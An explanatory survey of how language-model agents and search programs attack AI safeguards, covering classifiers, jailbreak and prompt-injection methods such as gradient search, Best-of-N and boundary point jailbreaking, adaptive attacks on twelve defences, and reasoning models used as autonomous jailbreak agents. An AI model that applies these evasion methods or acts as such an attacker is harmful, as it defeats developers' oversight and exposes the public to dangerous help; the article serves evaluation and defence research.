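# Language-model agents as attackers on AI safeguards

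## Safeguards, attackers and how an attack is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain chemistry, write working software and operate a computer on someone's behalf. People could use some of that help to do harm, so developers add safeguards, which are any measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help or obeying hostile instructions. Some people try to get past safeguards to do harm. Others do it with the developer's permission, to find weak points before attackers do, a practice called red teaming.

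At first, attackers typed their attempts by hand or wrote search programs to generate them. A language model can now do much of this work by drafting an attempt, reading the reply, working out why the attempt failed and drafting another. For anyone deciding whether a model is safe to release, it matters how much this lowers the money, time and skill an attack requires. Any estimate of this depends heavily on what counts as a safeguard, an attacker and a success.

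### The layers around a deployed model

The innermost layer is refusal training. Developers use feedback from human or AI raters to teach the model to decline harmful requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes such training as the first line of defence, but says that it does not yet prevent all misuse and that developers of frontier models now add separate classifiers as standard.

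A classifier is a second model that screens the main model's input or output and blocks what it judges harmful. Anthropic's original design, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier on the user's input and another on the model's output as it appeared. This pair could miss an answer that looks innocent on its own but is harmful in light of the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore built an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. Red-teamers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old pair and 2 in 226,000 against the new design. The new rate is about half the old one, but the comparison is rough because it relies on only two discoveries against the new design.

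Screening also costs money and gets in the way of honest users. The exchange classifier was about 50% more expensive to run than the old pair, so Cunningham and colleagues put a small, cheap classifier in front of a stronger one and sent about a tenth of the traffic on to the second stage. Later they added probes, which are very light classifiers that use the main model's internal activity directly. The final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for the original. A developer could stop nearly every attack by blocking nearly every request, so how much attackers can do depends partly on how much the developer lets other users do.

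Developers also use safeguards beyond classifiers, including controls on accounts. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a full set of safeguards for an imaginary developer. Identity checks make it hard to open a second account. The developer responds to repeated suspicious requests with a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and human reviewers report the worst cases to the authorities. The developer also pays people who report ways to get past the safeguards, and retrains its models against them every 24 hours. Real developers use similar safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), written before the release of the GPT-6 Astra model, lists trained refusals, classifiers, offline detection and "threat disruption", with a stricter refusal boundary for accounts the company rates as higher risk. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6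 System Card* (2026) adds automated systems that look across many conversations for unsafe patterns that no single message would reveal.

Testers often switch off the outer layers of safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests on the model without its production classifiers, and says those classifiers make a real attack much harder. A success rate from such a test covers only one of the layers that an outside attacker has to get through.

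### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and access

A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a model to provide help its safeguards should block. The attacker is the user, working against the developer's intent. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party and the user is the victim. The attacker plants hostile instructions in a web page, email or file, and the model obeys them when it reads the material while working for the user. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction and adds that the damage differs too. Jailbreaks mostly concern content that is dangerous to the public, whereas injections leak a particular person's data, delete her files or send mail in her name. OpenAI uses "prompt injection" more broadly, to include "direct" injection, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. Under the paper's distinction,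 this is closer to a jailbreak.

A universal jailbreak works, with little change, on many harmful requests. Developers worry about these most, because one discovery can be reused for every later question and by anyone who obtains a copy. Definitions vary in strictness: Clymer and colleagues require a simple procedure that turns any question into one the model answers as fully as it would without safeguards, while Cunningham and colleagues require success on a majority of the questions in a domain. Cunningham and colleagues tested with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks on their final system, nobody got answers to all eight in the detail an unguarded model would give. An earlier version with two classifier stages also withstood the paid bounty programme, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal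 jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools.

An attacker's access to the target matters as much as skill. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. Anyone has this access when the developer publishes the weights. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs. Nasr and colleagues distinguish black-box access that includes probabilities for each possible word from access that returns only text. A customer of a closed chatbot usually gets only text, and sends every query from an account the developer can monitor. Some attackers get around these limits by developing an attack on an open model and then trying it on a closed one.

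### The loop that makes an attack agent

An attack agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It proposes an attempt and sends it to the target as a query. A judge, usually another model, scores the reply. The agent then uses the score and the reply to guess what went wrong, and stores what seems useful for the next round or the next target. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) found the first part of this cycle, an attacker and an evaluator with feedback between them, in most of the automated systems it surveyed. In the *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) benchmark, for example, the attacker model receives feedback from its earlier rounds and has up to 15 rounds, stopping at the first success.

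Reflection and storage distinguish such an agent from a program that keeps trying at random. They are also the parts whose value is easiest to assume and hardest to show, because an attacker with 15 rounds will do better than one with a single round even if it learns nothing.

Agents can play two roles in an attack. In the first, the agent writes the attack text itself, and each new attempt requires another call to the attacker model. In the second, the agent writes a program that searches for the attack text, tests the program, and revises the code. People used to do this second job. Nasr and colleagues recount that when researchers attacked image classifiers in the 2010s, the best method against most defences was for a human to write some code and run it. An agent that writes the code takes over the researcher's work, while the program still does most of the searching and can run many times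 without further help from the agent.

### What a success rate counts

Most results in this field are attack success rates, which can be calculated in several valid ways from the same attempts. Suppose ten attackers each have fifty tries at each of 100 harmful requests. A typical attacker succeeds on 100 of its 5,000 tries, a success rate of 2% per attempt. Those successes fall on 40 different requests, so its rate per request is 40% if a request counts as a success when at least one of the fifty tries works. The ten attackers together succeed on 90 requests, so the rate pooled across all attackers is 90%.

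*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily published work confuses success in one try with success in the best of many. An influential comparison had credited one attack method with 89% success and an older gradient-based method with 31%. The first method drew 392 responses for each request and counted the request as broken if the best response was judged successful. The older method got one response. A request with a 1% chance of being broken per try would be broken about 98% of the time in 392 tries, so the comparison could not show which method was better. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unmodified harmful requests to an open model, Llama 2 7B, fifty times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged successful. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 purpose-built jailbreaks on that model, though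 with a different judge.

Changing the number of tries can reverse a ranking. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on one small open model, and the first led by 64% to 32%. With both capped at five candidate answers per request, the first trailed by 16% to 66%. The cap also cut the first attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of answers alone may not explain the reversal.

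Developers publish several kinds of rate side by side. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives the share of a fixed set of old attacks that the model refuses, the share of cases in which it withstands all of *n* adaptive attempts, and, for prompt injections, an average per query. That average rose to 99.79%, which is close to perfect for a single query, but the remaining 0.21% matters more to an attacker who can send thousands. Pooled rates show developers whether anyone in a group can get through, but they are a poor guide to any one attacker's chances. In a red-teaming competition run by Nasr and colleagues, for example, over 500 participants collectively succeeded in every scenario.

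### Who decides that an attack worked

Every attack success rate depends on the judge used to score the replies. The crudest judges search for refusal phrases and count every reply without one as a success. Other judges are small classifiers trained on labelled replies, large language models with written marking instructions, or people. Nguyen and colleagues scored one family of attacks with three automated judges. The success rate was 96.0% with a keyword judge, 62.7% with a trained classifier, and 2.7% with a language model that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. The researchers also read 50 of the final replies from one target and found that 31 only restated the request.

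Even a fairly accurate judge can distort a comparison. If the true success rate is *a*, the judge will report on average

(share of real successes it recognises) × *a* + (share of failures it wrongly passes) × (1 − *a*).

Suppose attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two targets, and a judge labels 80% of the replies from each target correctly. If the judge detects 90% of the successful attacks on the first target and wrongly counts 30% of the failed ones as successes, the measured success rate is 60%. If it detects 76% of the successes on the second target and wrongly counts 16% of the failures, the measured rate is 46%. This is Chouldechova and colleagues' example with the error rates filled in, and the 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors. Taking the best of many tries makes the measurement less reliable, because each reply is another chance for a mistake.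 A judge that wrongly counts 1% of harmless replies as successes has about a 63% chance of making that mistake at least once in 100 harmless replies.

Careful studies put effort into judging whether an attack succeeded. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) sent every apparent success to a panel of three judge models and took the majority vote. Cunningham and colleagues marked each answer against a rubric for that question and counted it as harmful only if it earned at least half the marks of an unguarded model's answer. This comparison is useful because an attack can reduce the ability the attacker wants to use. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 49% and 32.3% when it had to answer in the contorted forms that two of the attacks required.

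### Tries, money and uplift

Let *p* be the chance that a single try succeeds. A try fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent tries all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

At *p* = 1%, ninety tries give about a 60% chance of success. The formula assumes that every try is equally likely to succeed and that no try affects another. Real requests differ in difficulty, so the same success rate on one try can lead to very different rates after many. If each request has a 20% chance per try, fifty tries will succeed on practically all of them. If a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, the rate is still 20% after fifty tries. An agent that learns from earlier tries also violates the second assumption, since its later tries should be better.

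The average number of tries up to the first success is 1/*p*. The expected cost of a success is therefore

(cost per try) / *p* + human labour.

We compare two imaginary attackers, one cheap and clumsy, the other more expensive and more skilful. For the last row of the table, we assume that the attacker loses an account on one query in a hundred, and that a new account costs $20.

| | Cheap attacker | Skilful attacker |
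|---|---|---|
| Chance of success per try | 0.2% | 2% |
| Cost per try | $0.01 | $0.10 |
| Average tries to first success | 500 | 50 |
| Average spending on tries | $5 | $5 |
| Tries for a 95% chance of success | about 1,500 | about 150 |
| Average spending including lost accounts | $105 | $15 |

The two attackers spend the same amount on queries. Ten hours of expert labour at $100 an hour cost $1,000, two hundred times the query bill. This labour may be a one-off cost, however. If the ten hours produce a universal jailbreak that works on a thousand requests, the labour costs $1 per request.

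The two attackers differ in how many accounts they lose, and the developer's outer layer of safeguards is meant to make each loss set the attacker back. OpenAI's extra checks on cybersecurity and biology requests depend partly on the account's recent activity, and some users see a notice that their conversations have "multiple flags". According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, a blocked answer triggers an automated review, with human reviewers where needed, and misuse can lead to suspension. SC Media reported that the company also considers repeat behaviour when it decides on enforcement. An attacker who sends five hundred suspicious queries therefore leaves far more evidence than one who sends fifty. Clymer and colleagues measure the effect of bans in time. Their red-teamers keep their accounts during the main test, but each ban they would have received adds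 the hours that a separate team needed to get round the identity checks.

Uplift, for an attack agent, means the fall in budget or skill needed for the same success on the same target, compared with a named baseline. Clymer and colleagues instead use the word for the extra risk to the public from releasing an assistant compared with not releasing it. The size of an attack agent's uplift depends on the baseline. The skilful attacker in the table offers a tenfold uplift in queries over the cheap one, but no uplift in spending on tries. Its uplift in money is two-hundredfold when the baseline is the expert's $1,000.

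The simplest baseline is to repeat the same request. Nguyen and colleagues tested 50 harmful requests on Llama 2 7B without using any attack. When they made each request once, their language-model judge classified none of the answers as harmful. When they repeated each request a hundred times, the judge classified at least one answer as harmful for half of the requests, and an informal manual check put the share at about 42%. An agent allowed a hundred tries at that model would have to succeed on a larger share of requests before its planning or memory could be credited.

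## Gradient search and random search as baselines

Repeating a request is the weakest attack that an agent has to beat. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers also built search programs that find jailbreaks without planning, some of which cost only a few dollars to run.

### Gradient search

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced the best known of these programs, Greedy Coordinate Gradient. It adds a short string of tokens, the words and word fragments a model reads, to a harmful request. It then searches for the string that makes the model most likely to begin its reply by agreeing. If *x* is the whole input and *y* is the chosen opening of the reply, made up of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₕ, the program minimises

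L(*x*) = −log p(*y* | *x*) = −[log p(*y*₁ | *x*) + log p(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log p(*y*ₕ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₕ₋₁)].

The token-forcing loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the chosen opening. It is about 6.9 when that probability is 0.001, 0.7 when it is 0.5, and zero when it is 1. Zou and colleagues target only the opening because a request can have many acceptable answers, and because a model that starts by agreeing will probably go on to comply.

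The program uses the gradient to estimate which single-token swaps would lower the loss, tests a sample of them, keeps the best one and repeats. It swaps whole tokens because it cannot shift a word slightly, as it could the colour of a pixel. The search takes a lot of computation. A standard run evaluates the target about 256,000 times to produce one short string, based on figures from Nasr and colleagues.

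Computing the gradient requires white-box access to the target's weights. A customer of a closed chatbot usually cannot compute even the loss, because it depends on the probability of a reply that the model did not produce. The strings often look like gibberish because the loss does not penalise unreadable text. Defenders can use this to detect them, and *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists filters for improbable text among the defences that developers have added to refusal training.

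The method worked well on the open models of 2023. On Llama 2 7B, a single string optimised on 25 harmful requests succeeded on 84% of 100 new ones, compared with 35% for the best earlier gradient method. Strings built on open models also worked on some closed ones. The best single string from one run succeeded on 47% of 388 requests to GPT-3.5, 29% to GPT-4 and 2% to Claude 2. When Zou and colleagues counted a success if any of several strings worked, the rate rose to 87% for GPT-3.5 and 47% for GPT-4 but stayed at 2% for Claude 2. More computation did not always help, because long runs fitted the strings too closely to the open models and made them transfer less well.

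Human effort still helped a good deal. One of the researchers reworded the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and nearly all of them then succeeded.

These results are now out of date. Zhu and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks, including ready-made strings from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, and most did not get past Anthropic's production classifiers. Coding agents have since written better gradient methods, so Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which dates from 2023, is a weak baseline even for attackers who have the model's weights.

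### Random search

Some providers return the probabilities of possible next tokens along with the text. An attacker can use these instead of gradients, changing the input at random and keeping any change that makes an agreeable opening more likely. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* reports 100% success with this approach, as judged by GPT-4, on a dozen models, including GPT-4o and a model trained specifically against Greedy Coordinate Gradient. Expert labour contributed to the result, since the researchers wrote the prompt template that the search started from and sometimes adapted it to the target.

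Random search can also work using only the text of the model's replies. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made random surface changes to 159 harmful requests and sent up to 10,000 variants of each, stopping at the first harmful answer. They read every answer that their automated judge flagged. The attack succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where a single unaltered request worked 0.6% of the time. On GPT-4o, a hundred variants were enough for 50% success and cost $9.

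Altering the requests helped more than repetition alone. After 500 tries on Gemini 1.5 Pro, altered requests had succeeded 24% of the time, 3.5 times the rate for unaltered ones. But when Hughes and colleagues sent a successful variant again, it produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time, so an attacker gets little to reuse. Best-of-N usually yields one answer to one request, much less than a universal jailbreak provides.

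The success rate rose with the number of variants, *N*, roughly according to a power law:

−log(success rate) = *a* × *N*^(−*b*),

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the success rate was 41% at 100 variants and 78% at 10,000. These two points imply that *b* is about 0.28 and *a* about 3.2. The same curve gives 62% at 1,000 variants and does not reach 95% until about three million. Hughes and colleagues fitted such curves to the first 1,000 samples and predicted the final rates, at 7,200 or 10,000 samples, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. The predictions were too low for the models that proved easiest to break.

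The curve is slower than exponential because it averages over requests of very different difficulty, with easy ones succeeding early and hard ones taking many more tries. For a single request with a fixed chance of success per try, the chance that every try fails would shrink exponentially. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) accepts that such averaging can produce power laws but disputes that the attack data follow a clean one. Other researchers had reported a switch to faster, exponential growth at large *N*, which the paper attributes to the limited number of requests in the test sets. Once only the hardest few requests in a finite set are left, their individual exponential curves determine the shape of the overall curve. The figure of three million variants therefore only illustrates the formula.

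The number of tries, *N*, can mislead. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that the tries must differ, which requires randomness in the attack, the target or the defence. Sending the same text ten thousand times to a system that always gives the same answer amounts to one try. The paper recommends reporting how many distinct responses the tries produced. What repeated sampling finds is also unsettled. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that refusal training makes harmful answers less likely without removing them, so that enough tries will produce one, but they leave open the possibility that sampling only produces more incoherent answers that fool the judge.

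A program can also learn from its failures without planning. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) applied bandit algorithms to a stock of known jailbreaks. These algorithms are statistical rules that try several options and shift towards those that have worked. After the researchers removed the 60 best jailbreaks and left only the ten worst, three of the rules still achieved about 50% success on average across 15 target models, compared with about 20% for choosing at random. An agent that remembers which approaches worked should have to beat a rule like this before anyone attributes its success to reasoning.

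### Twelve defences against adaptive attack

Success rates also depend on whether the attacker responds to the defence. Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers should test a defence against an adaptive attack, one designed or adjusted for that defence. This is an old principle in computer security. Since Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote about military ciphers in 1883, researchers have assumed that the adversary knows how the system works.

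Most tests of language-model defences did not meet this standard. Researchers reused old attack strings or ran a generic program such as Greedy Coordinate Gradient with a small compute budget. Nasr and colleagues retested twelve defences with attacks they chose and tuned for each one. The original papers on most of these defences had reported attack success near zero.

Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks trusted text with delimiters, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds a protective instruction tuned by an optimiser. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor screen text for attacks. Data Sentinel and MELON look for prompt injections with a check the attacker supposedly does not know about. Data Sentinel, for example, asks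 a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the suspicious text, and treats failure to repeat it as a sign of injection.

The defenses performed much worse than first reported. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from a reported 2% to 96%. Circuit Breakers failed on every request in the test set, and StruQ failed in every case tested. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no injections, but the new attack got past it every time, and the model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy.

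Nasr and colleagues also compared a fixed attack with an adaptive search against seven of the prompt injection defences. Both were run on the same scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles tasks such as email and travel bookings. The search could use up to 800 queries per scenario.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
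|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without an added defence, so a test using only that attack would have given all seven defences a perfect score. The search succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of scenarios, typically after about 58 queries. PIGuard was the most effective defence on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the model completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it in place.

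Fixed tests overstate a defence's strength because its developers can train on the same attacks or similar ones, while a real attacker will write something new. Attackers may also know how the defence works. Against MELON on the open model Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no knowledge of the defence and 95% with a full description of it. Allowing more attempts also changes the result. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, the success rate was 0–1% when only the attacker's first attempt counted.

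In their tests of defences, Nasr and colleagues left out systems that plan all their actions before reading untrusted material, because injected text cannot change an existing plan and the attack would have failed in most of their scenarios. Such systems can handle only a limited range of tasks.

### Gradients, language models and people

The paper does not provide much basis for ranking kinds of attack, because the researchers chose the method they expected to work best against each defence. They used gradient search only on RPO, where it succeeded 96% of the time. Reinforcement learning, which rewards an attacker model for successful attempts and updates its weights, succeeded 98% of the time against the same defence. The researchers still call gradient methods unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work directly on text.

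Both of their automated text attacks already used a language model. In the reinforcement-learning attack, the attacker model received the target's output and a score, reflected on them, and tried again for five rounds. It was also given the methods section of the paper that described the defence. In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new attempts from a selection of earlier ones, with their scores and feedback. Both programs are therefore attack agents, and their high success rates are evidence of what agents can do. Using those rates as a no-agent baseline would hide much of the uplift from agents.

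As a group, the competition's participants still did better than the search, succeeding on all 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded on 69%. But hundreds of people had worked on these scenarios, and the search had run only once on each. Only three participants attempted all 29, and the best of them succeeded on 75%, while the other two did worse than the search. One run of the search was therefore roughly comparable to a strong individual in that contest, although the people did not put equal effort into every scenario.

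Nasr and colleagues tested whether the defences could fail against an attacker with plenty of computing power, but did not measure how much more effort each defence required of the attacker. Judging by their competition data, a defence can require considerably more effort even if it eventually fails. In one scenario with a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it, so an attacker would have needed about 28 times as many submissions per success. With GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, however, the success rate was slightly higher with MELON (2.4%) than without it (1.9%).

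### The strongest deployed classifiers

The classifiers that guard leading models against questions about biological weapons were a harder target than most of these defences. An outside attacker sees only whether the classifiers blocked an exchange. They block nearly every attempt at a difficult request, so the attacker cannot tell which of two failed attempts came closer to succeeding. Human red-teamers had spent about 3,700 hours attacking an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers and found a single universal jailbreak.

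In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, announced an automated attack that worked with only this yes-or-no signal. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack, a search algorithm in which no language model plans the attempts. In November 2025 the researchers ran it against the Constitutional Classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the input classifier on GPT-5.

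The algorithm found universal jailbreaks for both systems. Against Anthropic's classifiers it used about 660,000 queries and cost $330, and against OpenAI's it used about 800,000 and cost $210. The researchers then asked harmful biology questions that the algorithm had not seen and scored the answers for specific technical details. The average score on Claude, leaving out empty answers, rose from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% with basic follow-up prompting. On GPT-5 it rose from 0% to 75.6%. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met the standard for a universal jailbreak in its bounty programme, and both companies reproduced it.

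Davies and colleagues tried ordinary random search, in the form of a version of Best-of-N, against a much simpler classifier that they had built from a small OpenAI model. The search never found a working attack, while their own algorithm succeeded against the same classifier in about 25,000 to 30,000 queries.

The cost of the queries leaves out most of what the attack required. Davies and colleagues spent months developing it and used a jailbreak that people had found to get past the main model's refusals. According to AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with the institute's help. The attack on GPT-5 also ran on accounts that were exempt from bans. Ordinary accounts would probably have been banned, because the search sets off many flags. If an attacker lost one $20 account for every hundred queries, as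 in the previous section's hypothetical example, the 660,000 queries against Claude would cost $132,000 in accounts.

Because the attack requires hundreds of thousands of queries, AISI recommends monitoring across many interactions. A classifier that examines one exchange at a time can miss the finished attack, but a system that looks for suspicious patterns in traffic could detect the attack while it is being built. AISI also advises developers to use several layers of defence, so that one failure does not open the whole system. It doubts that better classifiers alone will be enough, since the algorithm can search again.

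Later results support that doubt. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic ran the attack against the company's deployed classifiers and tested the resulting strings on 25 harmful biology prompts with Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Between 92% and 100% of the exchanges got past the classifier. The attack reduced the models' performance on harmless biology questions by less than 5%, far less than many older jailbreaks do. These rates cover single exchanges and do not show whether account bans or traffic monitoring would have stopped the search before it finished.

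### What an agent has to beat

When an attacker has the weights and the model relies on refusal training alone, an agent has little room to improve the success rate. Gradient search already succeeded on most requests to Llama 2 in 2023, and random search guided by the model's output probabilities reached a 100% success rate on several open models. To improve on these methods, an agent would have to use less computation or break models since trained to resist them.

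When the attacker sees only text replies and the target has no strong classifier, the random-variation baseline is also cheap. The attack on GPT-4o cost $9. But GPT-4o is an old model, and a fair test would run random variation on the same target as the agent, with the same number of queries and the same judge. If the researchers want to credit the agent's memory, the test should also include a bandit algorithm.

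Random variation is too weak to be the only baseline against the strongest classifiers. AISI's algorithm is a much harder baseline to beat. An agent that only reduced the algorithm's $330 query cost would change little. It would matter more if an agent could replace the months of expert work, or find a jailbreak in so few queries that monitoring would have little chance to catch it.

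## Off-the-shelf reasoning models as attackers

AISI's algorithm cost little to run but took months of expert work to develop. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) argues that attackers no longer need such expertise to jailbreak many models, because an ordinary commercial model can plan and carry out the attack by itself. The paper calls jailbreaking an inexpensive activity "accessible to non-experts". Its experiment is the main evidence on whether agents reduce the skill an attack requires.

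### Four attackers and nine targets

The attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B, all reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Each received the same instructions, with one harmful request inserted, and then held a ten-turn conversation with a target. The attacker could plan in private because only its messages were sent to the target. Nobody trained the attackers for the task or intervened once a conversation had begun.

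An off-the-shelf reasoning model is close to the simplest possible attack agent. It adapts to the target's replies within a conversation, but it gets no score from a judge along the way and keeps no memory between conversations.

The researchers used 70 requests, ten in each of seven categories such as cybercrime, drugs and weapons, and ran 2,520 conversations across nine targets. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 then rated the harmfulness of each reply from 0 to 5. An attack counted as successful only if a reply scored 5, which was meant for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

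| Attacker | Requests with a full success | Average harm score | Refusals from targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 1.85 | 1,236 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87% | 2.19 | 1,014 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 1.70 | 801 |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% | 0.55 | 2,003 |

The confidence intervals for the success rates fit a sample of 70, which implies that an attack on a request counted as successful if any of the nine targets gave a full answer. DeepSeek-R1's 90% therefore means that it succeeded on 63 of the 70 requests, with nine conversations to attempt each one.

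The rates for the targets pool the four attackers in the same way. DeepSeek-V3 gave full answers to 90% of the requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 30B to 71%, GPT-4o to 61%, o4-mini to 34% and Llama 3.1 70B to 33%. Claude 4 Sonnet fully answered 2.9%, or two requests in 280 conversations. It refused in half of its replies, while DeepSeek-V3 refused in 4%.

The paper's headline figure, 97.14%, pools all the attackers and targets. It means that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one of the 36 attacker-target pairs produced a full answer. If each pair independently had only a 10% chance of success on each request, the pooled rate would still be about 98%. The share of individual replies that reached the maximum score was far lower, ranging from 2.3% for drugs to 7.9% for cybercrime.

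Some pairs of attacker and target still scored high. Against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, the three better attackers often averaged harm scores above 4.5 out of 5 for the most harmful reply in each conversation. An attacker who can choose a weak target may need only one conversation to get a harmful reply.

The journal version, *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (2026), appeared in *Nature Communications*. Its abstract has the same attackers, number of targets, 97.14% figure and claim about non-experts. The figure now appears as a "jailbreak success rate" and the number of requests is gone, which makes the pooling harder to notice.

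### The missing baselines

To check that the conversations caused these results, Hagendorff and colleagues also put each request directly to each target. The targets rarely gave harmful answers. DeepSeek-V3 did worst by the strict measure, fully answering three of the 70 requests (4.3%), compared with 90% in the main experiment.

The comparison is uneven, however, because DeepSeek-V3 received each request once in the control but faced four ten-turn conversations per request in the experiment. If every direct request had the same 4.3% chance of success, four independent tries would succeed at least once on 16% of requests, and forty tries would on 83%. Forty overstates the number of tries, since many turns in a conversation only prepare for a later request. Repetition also helps less when requests differ in difficulty. The researchers could have settled how much repetition mattered by repeating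 the direct requests.

The study also did not compare the agents with gradient search or random search. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks that take several turns, warns that a method may appear better because it has a larger search budget. Claude 4 Sonnet failed in only two of 280 conversations, which is hard to count as a strong attack by any measure. For the weaker targets, the study cannot show how much the agents' planning contributed beyond persistence.

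In the control, which used direct requests, Claude 4 Sonnet had the third-highest average harm score, at 0.46, yet it resisted the agents better than any other target. The control scores were all low and varied a lot between requests, so the ranking may be partly noise. The result is still a reason to doubt that testing a model with direct requests predicts how well it will resist an agent.

The success rate is also uncertain because it depends on the judges' scoring. Their scores rose and fell together closely, with an average intraclass correlation of 0.88, where 1 is perfect consistency. They agreed less well on exact labels, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The judges could therefore mostly tell a worse reply from a better one, but they often disagreed about the cutoffs between labels, and the success rate depends on such a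 cutoff. When Hagendorff and colleagues applied another study's more lenient scale to outputs from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share with the maximum score rose from 3.1% to 5.7%. Two of the three judges were also targets.

### Why a capable model can make a poor attacker

Qwen3 235B often revealed its plan to the target, although its instructions forbade this, and the target then refused. It also lost track of its role and began trying to prevent the jailbreak it was supposed to carry out. These failures have little to do with how much the model knows.

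The better attackers differed in how far they pushed the target. DeepSeek-R1 usually stopped asking for more once it had a harmful answer. It sometimes refused to continue on ethical grounds or drifted into summarising what the target had said. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to thank the target and end the conversation. It drew the fewest refusals of the four but had a lower success rate than DeepSeek-R1 or Grok 3 Mini, perhaps because it settled for less. Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail and had the highest average harm score.

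A model's value to an attacker therefore depends on whether it will follow instructions, keep a secret and do harm, as well as on its general ability. Some of this can change quickly. When DeepSeek-R1 stops, a user could ask the next question, and a small change in training could stop Qwen3 from getting confused or make Grok 3 Mini refuse. The 13% and the 87% describe particular versions of these models under one set of instructions.

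### Alignment regression

Hagendorff and colleagues argue more broadly that progress in reasoning makes existing models less safe, because each new generation of reasoning models could be used to break the safeguards of earlier models. They call this "alignment regression".

The experiment shows that some reasoning models of 2025 could break the safeguards of other models in use at the time. It does not show a trend, which would require testing several generations of attackers against the same targets. All the attackers were reasoning models, so the experiment also cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of general ability. A study of about 600 attacker and target pairs tests the role of relative ability more directly.

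Reasoning can also help the target. Young (2025), in *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, ran an automated attack against ten newer models, with 100 harmful requests for each. The attack succeeded on 97% of requests to Kimi K2, an open model from Moonshot AI, but on 42% of requests to Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning version with the same architecture. This is one pair of models, and differences in their training may explain some of the gap. Other researchers have found that reasoning makes models less safe, but Young suggests that those researchers often used attacks aimed at the reasoning itself.

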